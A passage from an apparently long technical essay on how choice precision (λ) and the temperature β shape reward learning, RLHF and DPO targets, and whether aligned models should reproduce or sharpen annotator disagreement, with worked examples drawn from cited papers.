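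Experimenters set the payoffs, so they can estimate λ from the choices. The fit is often good, but the estimates vary. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game. They cite studies in which the best value changed as players gained experience, and others in which a single noise distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games or auctions. In one experiment on the traveler's dilemma game, however, a single distribution did explain how behaviour changed with the payoffs.

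The size of the stakes also matters. Under the logit rule, multiplying all payoffs by 100 should make choices more consistent, exactly as multiplying λ by 100 would. But Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment in which choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A rule in which the odds depend on the ratio of payoffs, rather than their difference, fitted better. Players also differ, and *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, presents a version of the model in which each player has a different precision. The evidence from games therefore suggests that λ depends on the person, the task and the stakes, so a value measured in one setting may be wrong in another.

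### Can noise explain any behaviour?

Haile and colleagues also raised a more basic objection. They proved that, without strong restrictions on the noise, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game, provided that every action has a nonzero probability. This holds even if the noise must be independent across actions or have the same distribution for each action. It fails only under stronger restrictions, such as requiring both. A good fit may therefore reflect the freedom to choose the noise.

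Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two options worth 1 and 2. The better option has no noise. The worse one has noise of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. So 90% of the time, the worse option seems to be worth 3 and the person chooses it.

They replied by restricting behaviour directly. In a "regular" equilibrium, every action has a positive probability, and probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. Raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and actions with higher payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones. These conditions don't require the logit rule, but they exclude the rigged example. In the game above, they allow only q of at least 1/2 and p between 1/6 and 1/2, which is one sixth of all possible combinations.

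Haile and colleagues accepted that these conditions are testable, and added that comparing behaviour across games usually requires the further assumption that the noise stays the same when payoffs change. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested the model under this assumption without specifying the shape of the noise distribution. Their 96 subjects played card-matching games that differed only in the row player's payoffs. The test rejected the model for the pooled data, but did not reject it for over half of the subjects when each was tested individually. One explanation is that people differ too much for a single noise distribution to describe them all. The individual results are weaker evidence, since passing the test only means that some noise distribution could explain the choices.

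The objection matters more for reward learning than for experiments with known payoffs. Haile and colleagues point out that if any behaviour is consistent with any payoffs, behaviour in a single game reveals nothing about unknown payoffs. A reward model can learn utilities from comparisons only because its designers assume a particular form for the noise in people's choices, usually the logit rule.

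### Choices reveal only a product

Even if the logit rule is exactly right, we cannot infer λ and utility separately from choices. The rule contains only their product, so doubling every utility and halving λ leaves all probabilities unchanged. If a person prefers one answer to another 73% of the time, the utility gap could be 1 with λ = 1, or 1/3 with λ = 3. With more comparisons, we could estimate the 73% more accurately, but we still couldn't tell which pair of values is right.

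A learner therefore has to assume a value, λ̂. With enough data and no restriction on the size of the reward, it finds the reward r that explains the observed log-odds:

r(a) = (λ/λ̂) u(a) + a constant

Many reward models leave precision out of the formula, which sets λ̂ to 1. The learned reward is then λu, and precise annotators produce larger reward gaps than imprecise ones with the same values. Separating λ from utility requires outside information, such as payoffs set by an experimenter.

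### What happens when the assumed precision is too high?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied learners that assume the wrong λ. By one of their propositions, if a person mistakenly chooses an option whose utility is d below the best option's, the likelihood of the true reward given that choice is at most exp(−λ̂d), where λ̂ is the assumed precision. The likelihood therefore shrinks exponentially as λ̂ rises. For two options whose utilities differ by 1, the probability of a mistake under the true reward is 0.27 at λ̂ = 1, 0.047 at λ̂ = 3 and 0.00005 at λ̂ = 10.

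According to another proposition, the learner becomes more confident as λ̂ rises. At λ̂ = 0, it ignores the choices and keeps its prior beliefs. As λ̂ grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which the observed choice was not the best available.

Suppose a learner initially thinks it equally likely that answer A is better than answer B by 1 or that B is better than A by 1. In fact A is better, and a person with λ = 1 compares the two five times. This person has a 12% chance of picking B at least three times. If B wins by three to two, a learner with λ̂ = 1 gives B a 0.73 probability of being better, while a learner with λ̂ = 10 puts the odds in favour of B at 22,000 to 1. Both learners favour the wrong answer, but later evidence will correct the first much more easily.

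Assuming too low a value of λ̂ usually does less harm than assuming too high a value. In a single comparison, the true reward gives a correct choice a likelihood between 1/2 and 1, so lowering λ̂ can at most halve that likelihood. Raising λ̂ can bring the likelihood of a mistaken choice under the true reward almost to zero. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any λ̂, which is too strong because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule. In a single comparison, a reward that exaggerates the gap between the options gives a correct choice a higher likelihood than the true reward does.

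Their experiments used a simulated 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. A reward assigned a value to each colour, and the learner had to infer these values from one of three kinds of feedback:

- In a demonstration, the person steered through the grid.
- In a comparison, the person chose between two paths.
- In a stop, the person saw the robot's planned path and chose where it should end.

To estimate λ, Ghosal and colleagues first collected feedback on four known rewards, with five responses for each. The learner then received five responses about an unknown reward. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as the best policy for the true reward and 1 means doing as badly as acting at random.

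When simulated people were much noisier than the default λ̂ = 1 implied, fitting λ reduced regret for all three kinds of feedback to about the level the learner reached when given the true λ. When the default was too low, regret was hardly worse than with the fitted value, but the colour values were less accurate.

Fitting λ sometimes helped even when the errors were not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, or who gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a path. With both biases at once, the regret after learning from demonstrations was 0.37 with the default λ, 0.11 with the fitted λ and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. But fitting λ didn't help with demonstrations from people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next, and it gave no significant improvement when short-sighted people provided stops.

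The rule of erring low has an exception when the learner chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In one test, the true λ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed λ̂ = 1 for all three underrated comparisons and asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference. Even when λ was the same for all three, the best kind of feedback depended on its value. Comparisons were more informative at low λ and demonstrations at high λ, because a careless person with many options often picks one that gives little information about the reward.

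The results of a study with seven people were consistent with the simulations. The participants steered with deliberately slippery controls, which made demonstrations harder than comparisons. Fitting λ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. This calibration requires people to act as if an assigned reward were their own, which Ghosal and colleagues say may be difficult in some settings.

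### When is a wrong λ harmless?

A theoretical result seems to contradict these findings. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a model of human behaviour still lead to a usable reward. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is an action's long-run value. They write λ as β and call it a temperature, although a higher value means more consistent choices. They proved that a learner with the wrong λ still finds a reward that ranks all policies correctly, which is not true of any other error in the model.

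The formula for r(a) above shows why. The learner fits the same log-odds with a different multiplier, so it recovers the true reward multiplied by λ/λ̂. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected reward. But an error in the discount rate, which sets how much future rewards count, changes the relative values of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that for a wide class of models, even a slight error in the discount rate removes the guarantee.

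The two sets of results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and let the reward take any size. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner five responses, so a few mistakes could dominate. They also fixed the size of the reward by requiring the squares of the four colour values to sum to one. A learner under this constraint cannot compensate for a wrong λ̂ by rescaling the reward, so it may have to change the relative values of the colours instead.

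Even with unlimited data, the right order of policies is not always enough. One case is when training combines the learned reward with a fixed β. The target is then proportional to

p(y) exp( r(y)/β ) = p(y) exp( λ u(y) / (λ̂β) )

The temperature in units of utility is βλ̂/λ. Suppose the rewards in the earlier example with answers A, B and C are the annotators' utilities, and β and λ̂ are both 1. Annotators with λ = 4 then produce the same target that β = 0.25 gave before, and C's probability is 0.64 instead of the 0.05 it has with λ = 1. Better annotators therefore make the target much sharper even when β stays the same. The same dependence on λ applies to DPO.

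Adding rewards together can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose one group of annotators judges helpfulness with λ = 3, another judges safety with λ = 1, and the developer wants the two utilities to count equally. Answer X has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, and answer Y has 0 and 2, so Y is better by 2 to 1. But if both reward models are fitted with λ̂ = 1, X scores 3 and Y scores 2, because the helpfulness annotators' greater consistency triples the weight of their utility.

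Pooling annotators of unequal precision causes a similar problem within a single reward model. Suppose answers A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. An annotator with λ = 3 compares A with B, and one with λ = 0.5 compares A with C. A model that assumes λ̂ = 1 for both learns that B is 3 better than A and C is only 1 better, so it wrongly ranks B above C. If both annotators judged every pair equally often, the model would still rank the answers correctly, but it would distort the gaps between them. For example, with one annotator at λ = 3 and another at λ = 0.1, a utility gap of 1 produces 74% agreement with the better answer, and a gap of 2 produces 77%. The log-odds therefore rise only from 1.04 to 1.23 when the true gap doubles.

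Estimating a separate λ for each annotator can correct this. If one annotator prefers the better of two answers 95% of the time and another 73%, their log-odds are about 3 and 1, so the first is about three times as precise. The data determine this ratio but not the absolute values, since halving every λ and doubling every utility would fit the choices equally well. The method also assumes that the annotators have the same utilities, so people who want different things can look imprecise when they are not.

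### A different λ for each judgement

Precision can also vary from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed lowering λ̂ for individual comparisons in which the annotator probably fell for a cognitive bias. In the Linda problem, for example, people read a description of a politically active woman, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

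In their method, another language model estimates the probability D that a given preference reflects a bias. The comparison then gets its own precision:

λ̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which λ̂ equals one half, and k sets how abruptly λ̂ falls as D increases. On the larger of the two datasets, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, a preference with D = 0.2 gets a λ̂ of 0.998, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.047, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. In practice, λ̂ is close to a filter that keeps some comparisons and discards others.

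Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that each had a correct answer and an answer typical of a particular bias. They simulated biased annotators by making the biased answer win three comparisons out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its scores to train a language model, Mistral-7B, with reinforcement learning. On the larger dataset, which covers 29 kinds of bias, the resulting model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and about 1.7% for models trained with a random λ̂ or a fixed one between 0.1 and 1.

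Every fixed value fails, as the theory predicts, because a fixed λ̂ can only rescale the reward. If the biased answer wins by three to one, its reward is higher by (log 3)/λ̂, which is positive for any λ̂. The small β of 0.04 used in reinforcement learning then helps turn this majority into near certainty. Varying λ̂ across comparisons can reverse the result. When both answers have equal rewards, each comparison pushes the reward gap in proportion to its λ̂, so one correct comparison outweighs three biased ones if its λ̂ is more than three times theirs.

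The method also worked with other proportions of biased labels. With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for a fixed λ̂ of 1. With five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 1.8%. Starting from a different model, Qwen3-8B, the method raised accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the smaller dataset, accuracy improved by 8.3 percentage points over the original model, but the test had only 21 questions and the difference was not statistically significant.

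The method's benefit depends on how accurately the judge recognizes bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed λ̂. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. On the larger dataset, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to find the kinds that the judge systematically got backwards, and reversed its scores for them. It was important to judge the answer the annotator had chosen, not just the question. On the smaller dataset, a version based only on whether the question invited bias reached 9.4% accuracy, no better than a fixed λ̂, while one based only on the chosen answer reached 54.6%.

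These results show that varying λ̂ can undo the effect of a biased majority when another model can detect the bias. They are weaker evidence about real annotators, whose mistakes may be harder to detect than simulated ones. The comparisons with fixed and random values also don't separate the gain due to the remaining human labels from the gain due to the judge's own ability to identify the right answers. A low λ is also an imperfect description of bias. Under the logit rule, even a very imprecise person chooses the better answer at least half the time, while these simulated annotators chose the worse one 75% of the time. Lowering λ̂ reduces the influence of such choices but doesn't model their cause.

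## Should a model reproduce people's disagreement or sharpen it?

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model with an assumed precision λ̂ of 1 learns a reward gap equal to the log-odds of these votes, log(70/30), or about 0.85. In the target distribution, the odds of A over B are then

(reference odds) × (vote odds)^(1/β)

If the reference is neutral, giving both answers the same probability, a β of 1 reproduces the votes exactly. Lower values sharpen them.

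| Votes for A and B | Reference | β | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 50/50 | 1 | 70/30 |
| 70/30 | 50/50 | 0.1 | 99.98/0.02 |
| 51/49 | 50/50 | 0.01 | 98/2 |
| 70/30 | 80/20 | 1 | 90/10 |

In the last row, the reference already favours A, and its odds multiply those of the votes.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote odds to a power between 10 and 100. It gives the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the target would give the first policy more than 99.99% of the probability. Whether that is a fault depends on why people disagree.

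### Errors or different wants?

A 70/30 split in votes between answers A and B can arise in two ways. Everyone may prefer A but pick B by mistake 30% of the time, in which case the target should be sharper than the votes. Or 30% of people may really prefer B, in which case sharpening underrepresents that minority.

Asking the same people twice can distinguish these cases. If the votes for B are independent mistakes, a person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If people want different things and those wants are fixed, each person always gives the same answer. Two different people agree 58% of the time in both cases, so one vote per person cannot distinguish them. The test is imperfect because people may remember their first answer, and a lasting bias produces the same repeated answers as a want.

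If the votes are noisy judgements of one right answer, the appropriate sharpening depends on the number of votes. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time, errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be right before the vote. After seven votes for A and three for B, Bayes' rule gives odds of (7/3)⁴ for A, or a probability of 97%. A target with β = 0.25 gives the same odds. With 70 votes to 30, the exponent is 40 and the matching β is 0.025. With 51 votes to 49 and annotators who are right 51% of the time, the probability that A is right is only 52%, far below the 98% in the table. If people want different things, more votes only make the estimate of each group's size more precise.

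This calculation fails when annotators make the same mistakes, as Horter and colleagues' simulated annotators did. Disagreement in real datasets probably comes from both errors and differences in what people want. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and cite a view that much of this was random noise. People may also disagree because they have no preference, as when they choose between two synonyms.

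### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model should reproduce people's disagreement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on a reward learned from people's choices. Xiao and colleagues call a model "preference matching" if it gives each response y a probability q(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the logit rule applied to the learned reward r.

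They want a model to reproduce disagreement only on questions without a single correct answer. One of their examples is a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know how its customers are split, such as 90/10 or 20/80, and a model that always names the more popular dish doesn't show the size of the split.

The case for matching is strongest when one model answers the same question for millions of people, because a sharpened target then removes a view that 30% of them hold from nearly all the answers they read. A sharpened target is also fragile, since a small change in who labels the data can reverse the model's answer. At β = 0.01, a change in the vote from 49% to 51% moves the sharpened target from 2% to 98%, while a matching target moves by two points.

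To find a training objective with this result, Xiao and colleagues looked for a function R such that the matching distribution maximizes

Σ q(y) [ r(y) + R(q(y)) ]

Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each q(y) must equal the same constant at the maximum:

r(y) + R(q) + q R′(q) = a constant

In the matching distribution, r(y) equals log q(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

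R(q) + q R′(q) = −log q + a constant

The left side is the derivative of q R(q). Integrating and dividing by q leaves

R(q) = −log q + C₁ + C₂/q

The averages of the last two terms over q do not depend on the model. The average of −log q is the entropy, so the objective is reward plus entropy, with the entropy given a weight of exactly 1. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call it tuning-free, but the weight is 1 only because the reward model assumes λ̂ = 1. With any other assumed precision, matching requires β = 1/λ̂.

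They introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a minority's preferences practically disappear. A β well below 1 or a lopsided reference can cause it. When they sampled pairs of answers from two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the reference usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect length is responsible. If tokens have an average probability of about 0.37, an answer ten tokens longer is about 22,000 times less likely. Lopsided odds between two texts are therefore weak evidence that the model favours one opinion, since people can express any opinion in many ways.

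Matching has the same problem with near-duplicates as the logit rule. Suppose there is one way to write A and three ways to write B, and each version of B loses to A by 70 to 30. The logit rule gives A a weight of 7 and each version of B a weight of 3, so A's share is 7/16, or 44%, and B, the minority view, gets the other 56%.

Meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sensible answers, so the same effect can fill the target with nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy bonus, the model stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Llama-2-7B did better but sometimes repeated a single word hundreds of times.

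To solve this, they applied the entropy bonus only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and kept the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They proved that the target then matches preferences among the answers above the threshold. But they tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, and a 250-token answer almost never has a probability that high. The threshold could therefore matter only if it applied to smaller units, such as single tokens, which the theorem does not cover.

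They measured success by sampling two answers to each test prompt and calculating the KL divergence between the model's relative preference and the reward model's. The method reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining gaps are large, since a model that is certain of one answer when the reward model is evenly split has a divergence of 0.69. On Llama-2-7B, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method rewards entropy. These 2024 experiments were an early test on small models and do not establish that matching works in practice.

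Other work developed the same idea. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) fits a model's relative probabilities directly to the votes. It has an adjustable exponent, and when the exponent equals 1, the probabilities match the vote shares. The method needs the reference model mainly for answers outside the preference data. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as estimating a target distribution from preferences and proves that the error of its methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n comparisons.

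### Separating the temperature from the reference

Changing β alone cannot make a standard target match the votes on every question, because the reference leans differently on each. If the votes are 70/30 and the reference is 80/20, no positive β works, since the reference's log-odds of 1.39 already exceed the votes' 0.85 and any positive β adds to them. Matching the same votes takes a β of 1.92 if the reference is 60/40 and 0.38 if it is 20/80. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

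Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to two functions that the KL penalty combines. The divergence equals the cross-entropy, −Σ q(y) log p(y), minus the entropy of q. The cross-entropy term keeps answers plausible under the reference, and the entropy term keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight. Let β be the weight on entropy and wβ the weight on cross-entropy:

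J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) + β H(q) + wβ Σ q(y) log p(y)

As GX-Chen and colleagues found for an entropy bonus on top of the KL penalty, this tempers the reference, and the target is proportional to

p(y)^w · exp( r(y)/β )

Slocum and colleagues write α for the β in this formula and β for wβ. The standard target has w = 1, and preference matching has w = 0 and β = 1. If β = 1, people vote 70/30 for A and the reference favours A 80/20, the target gives A 90% at w = 1, 82% at w = 0.5, 73% at w = 0.1 and 70% at w = 0. Slocum and colleagues say that β = 1 recovers proportional representation, but this is exact only if w is zero or the reference is neutral.

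A small w also weakens the reference's protection against nonsense. With OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. If nearly all of them are nonsense and each has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁸⁰, their total probability is about 10⁻¹⁰. At w = 0.1, each string's weight rises to 10⁻⁴⁸ and their total weight to about 10⁴²². Unless the reward penalizes nonsense extremely heavily, nonsense then gets most of the target's probability.

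Slocum and colleagues held wβ at 0.1 and raised β from 0.1 to 1.1, so w fell from 1 to 0.09. This is equivalent to applying a sampling temperature of up to 11 to the standard target at β = 0.1, but over whole answers instead of single tokens. Unlike ordinary per-token temperature, it never changes which of two answers is more likely. The models' output got worse at the highest values of β but stayed mostly readable. One likely reason it stayed readable is that training started from a model that already wrote well and used only a fixed set of answers, so the models never reached the exact target.

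The team compared this method with DPO on Mistral-7B, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, it offered a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature, and for six it beat every other sampling method they tried. In stories about a doctor and a relative, DPO kept reusing the name Amelia. Sampling DPO at T = 1.4 gave more variety but also produced made-up words and fragments of code.

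On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Raising β helped here too, making them a better guide than they were before preference training, with similar accuracy. The best settings overall lay between standard training and β = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some sharpening helps because it removes random errors in the votes.

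*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proposes maximizing entropy subject to a minimum quality. If average reward measures quality, the optimal distribution is proportional to exp(r/β), and the required quality determines β, much as a KL budget does.

### Which answer is best on average?

A model that reproduces people's disagreement can leave more of them dissatisfied than one that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of users want A, 30% want B, and the model has no information about which answer a given user wants. A model that answers in those proportions gives users what they want 58% of the time, while one that always answers A does so 70% of the time.

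If the aim is to maximize average utility, how strongly people prefer an answer matters as well as how many prefer it. If the 70% gain 0.1 from getting A and the 30% gain 1 from getting B, always answering A yields an average utility of 0.07, and always answering B yields 0.3. Without a KL constraint, some single answer always achieves the highest average utility, so this aim also favours a sharp target, though not necessarily one centred on the majority's choice.

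Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how closely training on comparisons can approach this optimum. In their model, each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry model with precision λ, which they write as β. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the attainable utility. They proved that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

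D(λ) = (λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

even with unlimited data. D is 1.08 at λ = 1 and grows roughly as λ/2. Gölz and colleagues consider a λ of about 4.6 plausible, since a person then picks the worst answer over the best 1% of the time. D is then about 2.34.

The loss comes from the curve that converts utility gaps into choices. At λ = 4.6, a person with a utility gap of 0.1 picks the better answer 61% of the time, 11 points above chance. A person with a gap of 1 picks it 99% of the time, 49 points above chance. The second person's preference is ten times as strong but shifts the vote only about four times as much.

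Suppose 19% of people value X at 1 and Y at 0, while 81% value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. The votes are almost exactly tied, although X gives 2.3 times the average utility of Y. If there are many answers like Y and only one like X, a method that learns only from tied votes will rarely find X. D is the slope of the curve at zero divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. People who choose more consistently therefore reveal less about how much they care.

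| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(λ) | D(λ) |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about λ for large λ, at most D(λ)² | can grow exponentially with λ |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in head-to-head votes. It achieves the best possible guarantee regardless of the reference, the KL budget or which pairs are compared. Because it relies on votes, it would still choose A every time in the 70/30 example. RLHF fits one reward for everybody, and without a KL limit it selects the answer with the highest average win rate in the comparison data.

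With a KL limit, this average can mislead badly. Suppose λ is 4.6 and there are three answers. A minority of 4% values b at 1 and the others at 0. The majority values c at 1, a at about 0.22 and b at 0. Nearly all comparisons in the data involve c, and b does slightly better against c than a does because the minority strongly prefers b to c. RLHF therefore gives b a higher reward than a. If the reference almost never produces c, the KL limit prevents the model from shifting to c, and the model favours b over a even though a has about five times the average utility. At λ = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to cause the same mistake, and a then has about 500 times the average utility of b. If the compared pairs are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

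These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch in a follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, and analyse RLHF with limits on the size of the reward. They are more favourable to RLHF, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their title.

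### Different answers for different groups

The conflict between matching and average utility is less severe if the model has some information about who is asking. If there are two possible answers, and two equally large groups each value a different one at 1 and the other at 0, any single policy for everyone has an average utility of 0.5. Giving each group its favourite answer raises the average to 1.

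*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to this setting. Training a separate policy for each group works if the groups do not overlap. But a person may be both a parent and a coffee expert, and covering every combination of K groups could require training 2^K policies. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one distribution over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. After each comparison by a user, it updates the distributions for all of that user's groups.

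With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D(λ), measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups, though small groups need more data. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the bound for that group approaches 1. If group membership carries no information about preferences, no algorithm can improve on D(λ).

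Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They looked at six overlapping groups, including the whole population. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the algorithm, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with an untrained policy that served the four coffees with equal probability. Compared with the untrained policy, Nash learning raised average utility for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. The main comparisons contained no noise except for random tie-breaking. In that case D(λ) is infinite and the theory provides no guarantee. With noisy choices at λ = 4, the results were similar, at 1.09 for the algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning. The algorithm can protect only the groups that its designers name in advance.

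### When one answer is right

The case for sharpening is strongest when a verifier can check the answer. A vote for a wrong proof is a mistake rather than a preference the model should represent, and errors accumulate over long tasks. If a model that matches the votes gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 3% of the time. Sharpening each step with β = 0.25 raises the success rate for the whole solution to 72%. The verifier should supply the reward where possible, because sharpening votes also amplifies the majority's mistakes.

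Even so, a less sharp target can be better when the model can make several attempts. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the model uses coordinates in 1.7% of attempts and has a 13% chance of using them at least once in eight. A model that matches the 60/40 split has a 98% chance.

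Their experiments with Mistral-7B models on mathematics problems fit this reasoning. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and when the model had a single attempt. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, the model trained with their flatter target solved 10% more than the DPO model when each had 128 attempts and needed one correct answer. With 84 attempts, it matched what the DPO model achieved with 128.

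## What does β do in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Its β is the temperature of the same target distribution as before, but it also scales the gradient. These two effects can oppose each other, so raising β can leave the model closer to the reference after a long training run but farther from it after a short one.

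### From the target to the loss

RLHF goes from a learned reward to the target for that reward, and DPO works backwards from the target. Taking the logarithm of pᵦ(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [ pᵦ(y) / p(y) ] + β log Z

Any model q that gives every answer a positive probability is therefore the target for some reward, namely β log [ q(y)/p(y) ] plus a constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls this the model's implicit reward. The constant is β log Z, where Z is a sum over every possible answer that would take too much computation for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

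Let w be the answer an annotator preferred and l the one they rejected. The margin over the reference is

m = log [ q(w)/p(w) ] − log [ q(l)/p(l) ]

It measures, in nats, how far training has raised the log-odds of w over l. The implicit reward gap is βm, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks w is σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ(βm)

over all comparisons in the dataset. This is an ordinary classification loss, and training requires no sampling from the model.

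In this formula β occupies the place that choice precision has in the Bradley-Terry model, with the margin in place of the utility gap. Annotators with precision λ choose w with probability σ(λ[u(w) − u(l)]). With enough data and a flexible enough model, σ(βm) matches this probability, so

m = (λ/β) [ u(w) − u(l) ]

Only the ratio of β to λ affects the result. If the utility gap is 1, annotators with λ = 1 prefer w 73% of the time, and DPO at β = 0.1 produces a margin of 10 nats. Annotators with λ = 2 prefer w 88% of the time, and the margin becomes 20 nats. Doubling β to 0.2 brings it back to 10. DPO lacks the intermediate stage of standard RLHF, where developers could notice the change in precision because the reward model's scores would spread out, and could rescale the scores before training on them.

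DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so a fully trained model can still prefer the rejected answer. Suppose the reference favours the rejected answer l by 99 to 1, while people prefer the chosen answer w by 9 to 1. At β = 1, the target still favours l by 11 to 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy under the RLHF objective already prefers the answers that people prefer. Otherwise, they argue, DPO improves on the reference but may still disagree with people.

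### What happens when every label agrees?

If 90% of people prefer w to l, the loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies βm = log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, the margin is then about 22 nats, so training multiplies the odds of w over l by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

If everyone prefers w, the loss keeps falling as the margin m grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal model then gives l a probability of zero at any β. This happens because a unanimous preference fits the Bradley-Terry model only if the reward gap is infinite, which outweighs any finite penalty.

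Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer w, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. With a single vote per pair, every pair is unanimous.

Margins stay finite in practice, partly because developers stop training early and partly because the same parameters must fit many comparisons. β still matters under early stopping because it determines how soon the gradient from a pair shrinks. The loss on a unanimous pair drops to 0.01 when βm is about 4.6, which is a margin of 4.6 nats at β = 1 and 46 nats at β = 0.1.

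Standard RLHF is partly protected from the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models trained on unanimous labels do not fit them perfectly, so the learned reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise treats the learned reward model as an important source of regularization that DPO removes.

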